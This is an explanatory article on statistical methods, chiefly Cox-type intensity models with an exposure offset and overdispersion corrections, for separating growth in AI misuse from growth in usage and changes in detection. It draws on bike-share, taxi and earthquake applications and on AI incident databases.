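# Measuring AI misuse per unit of usage with Cox-type intensity models

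## Why does a rising count of AI misuse not show that misuse is becoming more common?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example to clone a relative's voice for a fake kidnapping call or to build phishing sites. AI companies count the conversations their monitoring flags and the accounts they ban, while public databases count incidents reported in the press. Cox-type intensity models are regressions that estimate how many such events to expect at a given moment, based on measured variables such as the day of the week or the amount of use. They are named after the British statistician David Cox, and researchers have fitted them to bike hires, taxi trips and earthquakes. Applied to AI, such a model might distinguish growth in misuse from growth in usage, which a bare count cannot do.

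In one quarter, a hypothetical chatbot service flags 200 misuse events in 100 million conversations. A year later, it flags 450 in 300 million. The number of flagged events has grown 2.25-fold, but the rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.5 per million conversations because usage has tripled.

It would be too quick to conclude that misuse has become rarer. Some misuse goes unnoticed, and the share that the service notices may have changed as well. The count one should expect is a product:

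expected count = exposure × misuse rate × detection probability

Exposure is the amount of use in which an event could have occurred. It is measured here in conversations, but it could also be measured in active users or, for self-driving cars, miles. The misuse rate is the number of misuse events per unit of exposure, whether or not they were detected. The detection probability is the chance that a misuse event is counted. Dividing the count by exposure gives only the observed rate (the 2.0 and the 1.5 above), which is the misuse rate multiplied by the detection probability. The formula leaves out false alarms, which would add to the count even though no misuse occurred. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the form used in regressions.

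Suppose the service caught one misuse event in ten in the first quarter. Then 2,000 events really took place, or 20 per million conversations. What the 450 flags mean a year later depends on a detection probability that outsiders do not know, and that the company may not know either:

| Detection probability, second quarter | Actual misuse events | Misuse rate per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
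| 5% | 9,000 | 30 |
| 7.5% | 6,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 4,500 | 15 |
| 25% | 1,800 | 6 |

The count and the usage are the same in every row. If detection fell to 5%, misuse per conversation rose by half. If detection improved to 25%, even the total number of misuse events fell, although the count more than doubled.

The right response for a regulator or a company depends on which factor changed. If only exposure grew, the safeguards work about as well as before, but the company needs more investigators to handle the extra cases. A regulator who wants to reduce the total would have to consider who gets access. A higher misuse rate suggests that the system or the people using it have changed. Perhaps a new model is more useful to scammers, or a trick for getting round the safeguards has spread. Better detection is an improvement, and a regulator who penalises a company for the higher count that results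 gives every company a reason to look less hard for misuse.

### Counts, rates and intensities

An event count is the number of events recorded in a given period. It needs a rule for what one event is, since ten flagged messages from the same scammer could be one event or ten. Even with a fixed rule, the count will vary by chance from quarter to quarter. The standard model of this variation is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at an average rate called the intensity.

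Intensity is the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. If the quarters in the example last 90 days, the average intensity of flags was about 2.2 a day at first and 5.0 a day later. Intensity may vary within a quarter, for example if it is higher on working days or jumps when a new model comes out. The expected count for the quarter is the intensity added up over all its days. Because intensity here is measured per day and the rate is measured per conversation, the intensity in the example could more than double while the observed rate fell by a quarter.

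In a Poisson process the variance of a count equals its mean. A service with an expected count of 200 flags will therefore typically record within about 14 of that number (the square root of 200), and seldom fewer than 172 or more than 228. A count of 450 is far outside that range. The drop from 2.0 to 1.5 per million is also too large for chance, at roughly three standard errors. Real misuse tends to come in clusters, as when one gang runs fifty accounts, so actual counts vary more than a Poisson process predicts. The main difficulty, though, is choosing between the rows of the table. A longer series or a sharper test would not help with that, because the rise in the count is equally significant under every row.

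### The denominator problem

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gave this difficulty its current name in AI. Santoro calls the count of observed harms the numerator and the number of opportunities for harm the denominator. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Santoro thinks the problem largely disappears only for self-driving cars, because both crashes and miles are on record. For deepfakes, there is no register of use and no agreed unit. One could divide by the number of synthetic files made, people who saw them, or situations in which a fake could do damage. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. In hospitals, the same adverse outcomes could be divided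 by the number of model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responded to an AI recommendation, or patient encounters involving AI, and each choice gives a different rate.

A count can double because of growth in deployment, more failures, more reporting or better detection. Santoro's essay is right that these explanations can't be told apart without a denominator, but its title arguably understates the problem. A denominator would identify only the growth in deployment. The other three explanations would still look alike, as they do in the rows of the table.

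The research behind the essay does treat detection as a separate factor. Santoro came to the problem while advising a project of the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that applies disease surveillance methods to AI incidents. Health agencies have long had to interpret case counts that change with the amount of testing as well as with the disease. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, list three things that confound incident counts: the true frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the scale of deployment, and the propensity of people to observe and report incidents. These are the factors of the identity above, with slightly different names. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use the same division, but the two papers share three authors, so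 their agreement is not independent support. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, make a similar point using crash reports for automated driving, where a system that covers more miles has more chances to produce a reportable crash.

The identity needs little support because it is close to arithmetic once its terms are defined. It is uncertain whether anyone can measure its factors for deliberate misuse.

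### What the public counts record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, after staying under 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor automatically scans news in many languages, and its monthly incident count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

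These totals mix accidents with misuse. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalled that the database uses the word "incident" partly because "accidents" would not cover intended harms. Reports of misuse seem to be growing faster than the rest. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other category. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the same database by cause, the proportion of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021. The rising proportion is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could also result from other kinds of incident getting less coverage.

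Usage has also grown very fast. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the growth of business spending on frontier AI in 2025 at over 300%. With growth this fast, 55% more incidents could well mean fewer incidents per use. The inference is loose, because ChatGPT users and company budgets are poor denominators for deepfake scams, many of which rely on image and voice tools. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, and for those we cannot tell whose usage to divide by.

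The detection probability has also been changing, and the database's own records show clearly how. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, publishes a list of new entries every three months. The list for August to October 2025 had 101 entries (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), and the next had 108 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). A gap in the numbering implies 109 entries for February to April 2026, and the count then rose to 148 for May to July.

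Part of that jump came from how the editor searched for incidents. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards in time. Twelve consecutive entries, numbers 1513 to 1524, concern Kosovo, equal to nearly a third of the increase over the previous quarter. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland that dates from June 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred, and told Booth that the longer rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

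The OECD total is even less closely tied to misuse. According to the OECD, it was about 18,935 when the newest entry was dated 10 November 2026 and about 19,565 on 2 December, an increase of about 29 entries a day. But the total includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. The 2 December entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include Elon Musk's interview remarks about human extinction and a talk in which the Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes. The total therefore rises when people talk more about AI risk, whether or not anyone misuses AI.

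The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that growing AI coverage accounts for much of the increase in recorded incidents. The share does not measure incidents per use, however, because AI news and AI use may grow at different rates.

### Total misuse and misuse per use

Even with perfect detection, the total amount of misuse and the likelihood of misuse in any given use would be different quantities. The likelihood is the misuse rate, and the total is that rate times exposure.

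Suppose detection in the invented service stayed at 10%. Actual misuse then rose from 2,000 events to 4,500, but fell from 20 per million conversations to 15. A fraud helpline has to plan for the 4,500 events, even though each conversation has become safer. A company checking whether its new safeguards work, or an insurer setting a price per unit of use, needs the rate per million conversations. Descriptions based on the count and the rate can both be true while appearing to contradict each other, and a company would probably rather publish the rate, because it fell.

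The count of harmful events has probably risen while their rate fell in at least one real case, though it involves failing safeguards rather than misuse. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot conversations related to self-harm rose about 1.7-fold in the United States from 2024 to 2025, while the relevant conversations tripled. They class the trend as "mitigating" and add that this label is compatible with large and growing absolute harm.

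The misuse rate can also rise while the count falls. If ordinary users leave a service faster than scammers do, conversations might fall from 100 million to 40 million and misuse events from 2,000 to 1,200. The rate would then rise from 20 to 30 per million conversations, even though there would be fewer victims. An alarm based on the rate would go off. That may be useful to the company, because its remaining traffic is more dangerous, but it would mislead a minister who took it to mean that crime was rising.

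Total misuse in this sense is still a count of events, and it equals total harm only if the events are about equally bad, which they are not. On 1 December 2026, the OECD monitor logged, as one event each, an AI-assisted break-in at Canadian government networks that compromised 125,000 documents and a set of fake photographs that started a dating rumour about two South Korean actors.

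## What is a Cox-type intensity model, and what has it shown about bikes, taxis and earthquakes?

A Cox process is a Poisson process whose intensity is random. In an ordinary Poisson process, the intensity is fixed in advance. It may be higher at 9 a.m. than at midnight, but the pattern repeats exactly, and only chance makes one Tuesday's count differ from the next. Few real series behave like this, because their intensity changes in ways that nobody can fully predict. For example, rain keeps cyclists at home, and a fraud gang starts work one week and moves on the next.

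### The Cox process and the other Cox model

In a Cox process, an intensity function Λ(t) is first drawn at random for a period such as a day. Then, given Λ = λ, events occur as a Poisson process with intensity λ. Statisticians also call it a doubly stochastic Poisson process, because both the intensity and the events are random. Only the events can be observed, not Λ. Yara and Terada (2026) give the general definition, which covers points in space as well as in time: a point process is a Cox process directed by a random measure ξ if, conditional on ξ, it is a Poisson process with intensity measure ξ.

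The second source of chance shows up in the variance. Write τ for the area under Λ, which is the number of events to expect once the intensity is given. The variance of the count N is then

Var(N) = E(τ) + Var(τ)

In a Poisson process τ is constant and only the first term remains, so the invented chatbot service had a standard deviation of 14 around its 200 expected flags. If the underlying intensity also varies between quarters, with a standard deviation of 40, the variance is 200 + 1,600 = 1,800 and the standard deviation is 42. This extra variation is called overdispersion, and it makes a quarter with 260 flags unremarkable, though the same count would be alarming under the Poisson model.

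Some of the variation in Λ usually has a visible cause, such as the weather or the day of the week. A Cox-type model regresses the intensity on covariates of this kind. The simplest version is log-linear:

λ(t) = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + …)

A one-unit rise in x₁ multiplies the intensity by exp(β₁). Usage can also enter the sum as an offset. Models differ in how much randomness remains in the intensity once the covariates are known. Yara and Terada assume none, so two days with the same covariates have the same intensity. Other Cox-type models allow the intensity to differ between two such days, for example two equally warm Tuesdays.

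David Cox introduced this process in 1955. His proportional hazards model, from 1972, is much better known, and "Cox model" in a medical paper nearly always means the 1972 model. It describes the time until an event happens to an individual, such as a patient's death after an operation. The hazard, which is the risk at time t for a patient who has survived until then, is h₀(t) exp(βx), where h₀ is a baseline that all patients share and x might be the patient's age. Comparing patients who are at risk at the same moment cancels h₀, so the analyst can estimate β without knowing the baseline.

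A proportional hazards model requires a list of individuals and how long each was observed, so a company that followed every account from opening to ban could use one. A Cox process requires only the times of the events, without a record of who might have caused one but didn't. Public incident databases have event times but no such record.

### Splitting a day into a total and a shape

*Cox Point Process Regression* (Gajardo and Müller, 2021) is about estimating how a whole intensity curve depends on a covariate, without assuming a formula for the curve. The data are replicates, or repeated runs of the same process. In the bike example, each replicate is one day's list of the times people took out bikes, together with that day's temperature.

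They split the day's intensity into two parts:

Λ(t) = τ × f(t)

The intensity factor τ is the expected total for the day. The shape f describes when in the day the events fall, and the area under it is one. A station with 100 hires and a station with 1,000 have the same shape if the same fraction of hires falls in each hour. In a Poisson process, once the number of events in a day is given, their times are independent draws from f, so τ can be estimated from the count and f from the times.

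Gajardo and Müller estimate the total, τ, with a conventional regression. For τ at 18°C, they take a weighted average of the counts on days with temperatures near 18°C, giving more weight to closer temperatures and correcting for any slope. They can use a day's count in place of its unobservable τ because the count's expected value, given that day's intensity, is τ.

Averaging the shapes of different days takes more care. Suppose commuters take bikes at around 8 a.m. on one day and at around 10 a.m. on a snowy one. Averaging the two curves hour by hour gives a day with two low humps, which resembles neither. Gajardo and Müller instead average the quantile functions. The quantile function Q(p) is the time by which a fraction p of the day's events have happened. If one day has hires at 8, 9, 17 and 18 o'clock and another has hires at 10, 11, 17 and 20, this method pairs the hires in order and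 gives a day with hires at 9, 10, 17 and 19. For the commuters, it gives a single peak at around 9 a.m.

This average comes from a particular way of measuring how far apart two shapes are, the Wasserstein distance:

d²(f₁, f₂) = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(p) − Q₂(p))² dp

This distance measures how far the events of one day would have to move along the clock to match the events of the other. The mean shape at temperature x, called a Fréchet mean, is the shape with the smallest expected squared distance to the shapes of days at that temperature. Its quantile function is E(Q | X = x). In practice some regression weights are negative, so the weighted average may not be a valid quantile function (it might decrease in places). The method then uses the nearest valid one.

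To compare two full intensities, Gajardo and Müller add the squared difference in their totals to the squared distance between their shapes. This lets them fit the total and the shape in separate regressions, and the relative weight of the two terms doesn't affect the result. They then multiply the fitted total by the fitted shape to get the estimated intensity curve.

That curve shows a typical day, which is not quite the same as an average one. Gajardo and Müller argue that the ordinary average can badly distort the pattern, as the example of the snowy commuters shows. But a manager deciding how many bikes to have ready at 9 a.m. would want the ordinary average for that hour, and a misuse team deciding how many people to put on the night shift would want it for those hours.

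Categories such as "Friday" have no neighbouring values to smooth over, as temperature does, so Gajardo and Müller use a second, global version of the method for them. A linear regression's prediction at x can be written as a weighted average of the responses, with weights 1 + (X − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the covariates. The global version applies the same weights to totals and quantile functions, which extends linear regression to whole intensity curves.

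### Why the method needs many days

One day's record cannot determine that day's intensity exactly. If a station records 100 hires, the intensity factor τ may have been 100, but 90 or 110 would fit nearly as well. Given τ, the count has mean τ and variance τ, so it typically differs from τ by about √τ, or roughly 10 hires here. No more data can be collected about that day, and dividing the record into minutes adds no information about the day's total intensity.

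With many days at about 18°C, the analyst learns the mean intensity for such days, though still not the intensity of any one day. Each count is a noisy measurement of its own day's τ, and the noise averages out across days, as errors in the response do in ordinary regression. This works only if the days are comparable. Gajardo and Müller assume that the pairs of covariate and intensity are independent draws from the same distribution.

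Estimating the shape requires many events within each day as well as many days. If every day had exactly one hire, each day's estimated quantile function would be flat at the time of that hire, and averaging over any number of days would put all hires at the same mean time. The theory therefore assumes that the number of events per day grows with the number of days n. The count on day i follows a Poisson distribution with mean αₙτᵢ, where the multiplier αₙ is the same for all days and tends to infinity as n grows.

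The multiplier creates a problem for the total, because the data depend only on the product αₙτᵢ. Doubling αₙ and halving every τᵢ would give exactly the same counts. Gajardo and Müller deal with this by dividing by the average count over all days, which removes αₙ. What they can then estimate is

E(τ | X = x) / E(τ)

The result is known only up to the constant E(τ). It can show that an 18°C day has, say, 1.5 times the intensity of the average day, or three times that of a 2°C day, but the absolute value of τ stays unknown. One can still average the recorded hires on 18°C days, and Gajardo and Müller point out that this average estimates the right quantity when the scale of the process is fixed. The constant reflects a scale that is hidden by an unknown multiplier.

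For misuse, the detection probability is such a multiplier. If a service catches one misuse event in ten on every day of the year, its flags can show that weekends have half the intensity of weekdays, although the true number of events remains unknown. If it catches 5% in March and 25% in April, the multiplier differs between the two months and does not cancel when they are compared.

Gajardo and Müller prove how fast the errors shrink:

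| Part of the estimate | Local version (e.g. temperature) | Global version (e.g. type of day) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative total | n^(−2/5) | n^(−1/2) |
| Shape | n^(−2/5) + αₙ^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) + αₙ^(−1/4) |

The estimate of the whole curve converges at the same rate as the estimate of the shape. Halving a term of order n^(−2/5) takes about 5.7 times as many days, and halving one of order n^(−1/2) takes four times as many. Halving the αₙ term takes sixteen times as many events per day. For the local version to reach n^(−2/5), the number of events per day must grow at least as fast as n^(8/5). Ten times as many days would therefore require about forty times as many events in each day. For the global version to reach its best rate, events per day must grow at least as fast as n². The proofs also require τ and f to stay above a positive minimum, which rules out days or hours when events almost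 never happen.

Gajardo and Müller ran a thousand simulations at each of three sample sizes: 100, 200 and 500 replicates. The errors fell as the samples grew. Their settings imply an average of about 1,750 events per replicate in the smallest samples and about 6,300 in the largest. The AI Incident Database gained roughly one incident a day in 2025. Its entries might support a regression for monthly totals, but they are far too few to show how the incident rate changes over a day. A large AI company's internal flags could be numerous enough for that.

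Sparse days are less of a problem if we assume more structure. Gervini and Khanal (2018), in *Exploring patterns of demand in bike sharing systems*, studied 458 stations of Divvy, Chicago's bike-sharing system, over 244 days. The busiest station had 85,314 trips and the quietest had 29. For each station, they used all the days together to fit a mean curve and a few typical deviations from it, then described each day by how strongly it showed each deviation. Data from the other days therefore help determine the shape of the curve for a day with few trips. This only works if the days follow the same patterns, so the method depends even more on comparable replicates.

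### Bikes, taxis and aftershocks

Gajardo and Müller's bike study used a Divvy station on East South Water Street and the five nearest stations south of the Chicago River. The replicates were weekdays in 2017, and the covariate was the day's temperature at a nearby weather station. They used a bandwidth of 1.5°C, so the estimate for 18°C used days between 16.5°C and 19.5°C.

Days above 10°C had a higher intensity at every hour than colder days. Both warm and cold days had peaks at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., presumably from commuting, and the afternoon peak was higher. Warm days also had a smaller bump around noon. Gajardo and Müller then divided the curve for 18°C by the curve for 2°C. The ratio was much higher around noon than at either commuting peak, and higher at the morning peak than at the evening one. They interpret the ratio as a measure of how optional a bike trip is, since people skip a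 lunchtime ride in the cold but still have to get home. The theory also supports ratios best, because the unknown constant cancels out.

It is less certain that temperature is the cause. Warm days in Chicago are also long and fall in the tourist season, so a regression with temperature as its only covariate attributes the effects of daylight and tourism to temperature. This hardly affects forecasts of hires, but it would matter a great deal to someone estimating the effect of one warm day in January.

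The taxi study used yellow taxi pickups at Penn Station in Manhattan in 2017. Each day was again a replicate, and the covariate was the type of day: Monday to Thursday, Friday, Saturday or Sunday. From Monday to Thursday, intensity peaked at 8 a.m. and reached a lower peak in the evening. On Fridays the evening peak was the higher of the two. On Saturdays the peaks came around noon and 8 p.m. Sunday's intensity was highest late in the day, and after 4 p.m. it exceeded that of every other type of day. Gajardo and Müller suggest that commuters, shoppers and returning weekend travellers explain these patterns, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from pickup times.

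They also argue that a Poisson model suits taxi trips because many people who act independently, and who each rarely take a taxi, together produce something close to a Poisson process, as telephone callers do at an exchange. Misuse by thousands of unconnected users would fit this description, but the clusters that gangs produce do not.

In the third study, each replicate is a large earthquake in Chile between 1980 and 2017, together with its aftershocks over the next two months. Gajardo and Müller used the magnitude of the first shock as the covariate. They drew fifteen mainshocks at random from each of five magnitude classes, starting with the strongest. To keep the replicates separate, they required mainshocks to be more than two months apart and every later shock in the window to be weaker than the first.

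After a magnitude 8.0 earthquake, the estimated intensity started high and fell steeply. This agrees with the modified Omori law, an older rule in seismology that the rate of aftershocks falls as a power of time. After a magnitude 6.3 earthquake the curve was mostly flat, and below magnitude 6 it was flatter still, probably because most of the shocks counted there were part of Chile's ordinary seismic activity. Gajardo and Müller had not built the Omori law into the model, so the agreement with it is the best evidence in the paper that the method recovers real patterns.

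The Chilean design might work better for AI than the daily one. A company could treat each release of a model as time zero and compare the flags in the following two months. But it would have only a few releases, often less than two months apart.

Choiruddin, Aisah and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying effect of geological factor on distribution of earthquake occurrences*, analysed a single map of 1,080 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the Indonesian region of Sulawesi and Maluku between 2009 and 2018. Because they had no replicates, they assumed the log-linear formula, with the distances to the nearest subduction zone, volcano and fault as covariates. They also tried several forms of random variation, including cluster models in which unobserved mainshocks scatter aftershocks around them. The distances to subduction zones and volcanoes had significant effects, and two of the cluster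 models fitted well. A single record was enough to fit the formula because it has only a few coefficients, but there are no other runs of the process that could show whether the formula is wrong.

In all these applications, the covariates are external conditions that the counted events do not affect. Bike hires do not change the temperature, and taxi rides do not change the day of the week. Aftershocks can set off further aftershocks, which self-exciting models describe, but they do not change the magnitude of the first shock. Nobody tries to evade the count either, since riders have no reason to hide a hire from Divvy and earthquakes do not respond to being monitored. Gervini and Khanal note that bike pickups understate demand because people who find a station empty have to look elsewhere, but this undercount comes from a shortage of bikes, not from riders adapting to being counted.

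Gajardo and Müller also do not divide by exposure in any of the three studies. For the taxis, a natural exposure would be the number of passengers leaving Penn Station. On Sunday evenings, more people may arrive or each may be more likely to take a taxi, and the estimated intensity rises in the same way in both cases. A taxi dispatcher can ignore the difference, but measuring misuse per unit of usage requires telling the two cases apart. Applied to misuse, such a model estimates how the product of exposure, misuse rate and detection probability varies with the covariates, and adding more days does not separate the factors.

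### A trend that repeats every year

Consecutive days are rarely independent. A heatwave lasts a week, and so may a fraud campaign. Gervini and Kopischke (2026), in *Trend and seasonality estimation for point-process time series*, treat the days as a time series. On day t and at hour u they write the intensity as

log Λₜ(u) = μ(u) + c(t) + sⱼ(u) + Yₜ(u)

The curve μ is the baseline daily pattern. The trend c(t) shifts the whole curve up or down, sⱼ adjusts for the day of the week, and Yₜ is random variation with mean zero that may be correlated from one day to the next. These terms have multiplicative effects on the intensity, so c(t) = log 2 doubles the expected count at every hour.

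They fit the model as if Yₜ were zero and then show that the estimates are still consistent as long as the correlation between days falls to zero as the days get further apart. Their simulated days averaged about 13 events, far fewer than Gajardo and Müller's. With 300 days, the error in the estimated trend was 0.188 when the random variation was strongly correlated between days, compared with 0.103 when it was independent.

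The application uses three Divvy bike stations in 2016. Between winter and summer, demand rose thirty-fold at the Shedd Aquarium, nine-fold at a residential station and three-fold at one in the city centre. The residential station had weekday peaks at 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the central one had a single weekday peak at 6 p.m., and the aquarium had a peak at 3 p.m. every day. Without a seasonal adjustment, a comparison of January with July at the aquarium would show a thirty-fold increase that is entirely seasonal.

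To estimate the trend, Gervini and Kopischke assume that it repeats with a fixed period, which for bikes is a year. This is reasonable for bike use, which follows the temperature, but it does not fit AI usage. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold in roughly two years, and with a constant misuse rate and detection probability, the expected number of flags would have grown by the same factor. A trend that repeats every year cannot capture this growth. The leftover growth would end up in Yₜ, which would be low throughout the first year and high throughout the second, although the model requires Yₜ to behave the same way at all times.

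Restricting the analysis to one year doesn't solve the problem. A flexible curve can follow growth over that year, but it cannot separate growth from seasonal change because each month appears only once in the data. Gervini and Kopischke's fits use a single year, so they do not test whether the trend repeats.

One could represent steady growth by adding a straight line to the logarithm of the intensity. The estimate would then depend on growth being close to exponential, and the slope of the line would be the sum of the growth rates of exposure, the misuse rate and the detection probability.

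Using the measured number of users as a covariate, as Gajardo and Müller use temperature, looks more promising but has a related problem. A temperature of 18°C occurs in both May and September, so we can compare days with the same temperature that differ in other ways. But a steadily growing service reaches each level of usage only once, so comparing high usage with low usage also means comparing later periods with earlier ones, and the models, safeguards and monitoring have all changed in between.

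### One long record, and neural networks

Some newer methods don't need independent replicates. *Nonparametric Bayesian intensity estimation for covariate-driven inhomogeneous point processes* (Giordano, Kirichenko and Rousseau, 2023) shows that a single record can be enough if it covers an ever larger area and the covariates keep taking the same range of values. For wildfires in Canada, two distant places with the same temperature and rainfall act as replicates of each other. The covariates must be stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that their statistical behaviour is the same everywhere and that a large enough area shows all of it. A growing number of users doesn't meet this condition because its statistical behaviour changes over time.

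Gyotoku, Muni Toke and Yoshida (2025), in *Deep learning of point processes for modeling high-frequency data*, use a neural network to learn how the intensity of stock market orders depends on market conditions. They too work with one long record. Because trading is busier at some hours than at others, they assume only that whole periods, such as trading days, are statistically similar, and that the covariates' dependence on their past values fades quickly. These assumptions let them bound the prediction error without assuming that days are independent, but they still rule out long-term growth.

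They also study a ratio model, which returns to the idea behind proportional hazards. Suppose several types of event share an unknown baseline, so that type i has intensity λ₀(t)λᵢ(x). The baseline cancels when we calculate the share of events that belong to type i. Gyotoku and colleagues use this to remove the daily ups and downs of the market. An AI company could use the same method to estimate what share of its flags concern phishing without measuring usage, provided that growth in usage and changes in detection affect all types of flag equally. The method could not estimate the overall misuse rate, which would cancel along with the baseline.

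Yara and Terada return to independent replicates but drop the requirement that the intensity stay above a positive minimum. This is useful for rare events, which may have an intensity near zero for hours. The usual proofs fail in such cases because they measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the estimate is zero where events can occur. Yara and Terada use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two intensities and stays finite. They also show that neural networks can handle many covariates if the intensity is built from simpler functions of a few variables each.

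The neural network's advantage appears only with a lot of data. In simulations with one covariate and about 30 events per replicate, the network had an error of 0.728 with 100 replicates, compared with 0.120 for a conventional kernel method, which averages over similar replicates. With 1,000 replicates the two errors were about equal. With five covariates and 10,000 replicates, the network's error was 0.019 and the kernel method's was 0.144. But if each replicate is one day, 10,000 replicates are 27 years of data, and no AI service has existed in a comparable form for a tenth of that time.

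Yara and Terada's test on real data supports the same conclusion. They predicted when twelve neurons in the visual cortex would fire, using 3,024 presentations of visual patterns. Taking the pattern into account with a kernel method improved the prediction score by 0.389 over a method that ignored it, and the better of two neural networks added a further 0.029. Choosing the right covariate therefore mattered far more than choosing the more sophisticated estimator. The held-out presentations came from the same session as the rest, and Yara and Terada leave to future work a chronological test, in which the model predicts later data from earlier data. A chronological test matters most for misuse counts, because a company would fit the model to past months and apply it to the next one.

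## How is usage put into the model?

The bike and taxi regressions describe events per hour or per day. An analyst who wants events per conversation has to add usage to the equation, and the usual way is to enter it as exposure:

log λ(t) = log E(t) + β₀ + s(t) + β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + …

Here λ(t) is the expected number of counted misuse events per day, and E(t) is the number of conversations per day, though any other measure of usage could replace it. The baseline β₀ sets the overall level. The calendar terms s(t) raise or lower the intensity at particular times, such as Saturdays or December. The x's are covariates, such as an indicator that is 0 before a new safeguard takes effect and 1 afterwards.

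Moving log E(t) to the left-hand side gives log(λ/E), so the rest of the equation describes the observed rate. Statisticians call log E(t) an offset. In insurance, where exposure is the length of time a customer has cover, *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) treats the offset as an explanatory variable whose coefficient is fixed at exactly 1 instead of being estimated like the others.

The other coefficients are then logarithms of rate ratios. If the safeguard's coefficient is β₁ = −0.288, the rate after the safeguard is exp(−0.288) = 0.75 times the rate before, other things being equal. This is a ratio of observed rates, so a change in detection would affect it just as a change in misuse would.

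Dividing each count by usage and running an ordinary regression on the resulting rates discards information about how reliable each rate is. A rate of 1.5 per million could come from 450 flags in 300 million conversations or from 3 flags in 2 million. Chance typically moves the first rate by about 0.07 per million and the second by about 0.87. A Poisson model of the raw counts accounts for this difference. Dividing first is still common. *Counter culture*, a paper on counts of animal behaviour, surveyed the literature and found that only 40% of the studies from 2022 modelled the counts themselves. *Do Not Divide Count Data with Count Data* simulated pollination data and found that, in some settings, a count model was more than four times as likely as a model of the rates to detect a real effect.

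### Fitting two quarters by hand

If a period has an expected count of μ, the Poisson probability of recording y events is e^(−μ) μ^y / y!. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all periods:

ℓ = Σ (y log μ − μ − log y!)

The maximum likelihood estimates are the coefficients that maximize ℓ and so make the recorded counts most probable. If the exact event times t₁, t₂, … are known, the log-likelihood is Σ log λ(tⱼ) − ∫ λ(t) dt, which gives the same estimates when the rate is constant within each period.

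The invented chatbot service flagged 200 events in 100 million conversations and, a year later, 450 in 300 million. Let x be 0 in the first quarter and 1 in the second, and measure exposure in millions of conversations. The expected counts are

μ₁ = 100 exp(β₀)  and  μ₂ = 300 exp(β₀ + β₁)

With two coefficients and two counts, the model fits the counts exactly, so exp(β₀) = 2.0 flags per million and exp(β₁) = 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. The standard error of β₁ is √(1/200 + 1/450) = 0.085. A 95% interval for β₁ is −0.288 ± 1.96 × 0.085, which corresponds to a rate ratio between about 0.63 and 0.89 after taking exponentials.

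Under a constant rate, the pooled quarters give 650 flags in 400 million conversations, or 1.625 per million, and expected counts of 162.5 and 487.5. The recorded counts are about 250 times less probable under this model than under the one with a falling rate. If the flags follow a Poisson distribution, the observed rate fell.

### Counts that vary more than Poisson

Flags probably don't occur independently. Suppose every flag comes from a gang, and each gang produces ten. The service has then seen 20 independent gangs and later 45, rather than 200 and 450 independent events, and the standard error of the log rate ratio becomes √(1/20 + 1/45) = 0.27. The estimated rate ratio is still 0.75, but its interval now runs from about 0.44 to 1.27, so the data no longer establish that the rate fell.

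This is the quasi-Poisson correction for overdispersion. It keeps the Poisson equation for the mean and lets the variance be φ times the mean, where φ is a constant, here 10. All the standard errors grow by a factor of √φ. The coefficients stay the same, which is reasonable if the equation for the mean is right. In the bike model of Gervini and Kopischke, for example, extra random variation raises the fitted baseline by half its variance on the log scale but does not distort the trend.

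The negative binomial model sets the variance to μ + αμ² instead. If α is 0.045, the variance is again ten times the mean at a count of 200, but 21 times the mean at 450. The interval for the rate ratio widens a little further, to between 0.41 and 1.38. The two models differ more as the service grows. Under quasi-Poisson, more flags always narrow the interval, which makes sense if more flags mean more gangs. Under the negative binomial, the standard error for comparing two periods never falls below √(2α), or 0.3 here, however many flags there are. This makes sense if each quarter has its own conditions that raise or lower all misuse together, because averaging those out takes more quarters, not a larger service.

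Abraham and colleagues model deepfake incidents using a negative binomial distribution with α = 1.5. If α has its usual meaning, the count for a month with ten expected incidents has a variance of 160 instead of 10. They also tried values of α between 0.5 and 2 and found the same pattern of phases.

The factor of ten in the example is an assumption, because a model that fits both quarters exactly leaves no errors from which to estimate φ. With n periods and p coefficients, a common estimate is

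φ = Σ ((y − μ)² / μ) / (n − p)

Splitting the quarters into weeks would give more periods, but the formula could still understate the uncertainty. It treats the weeks as independent, even though a gang that works for two months raises eight or nine weekly counts in a row.

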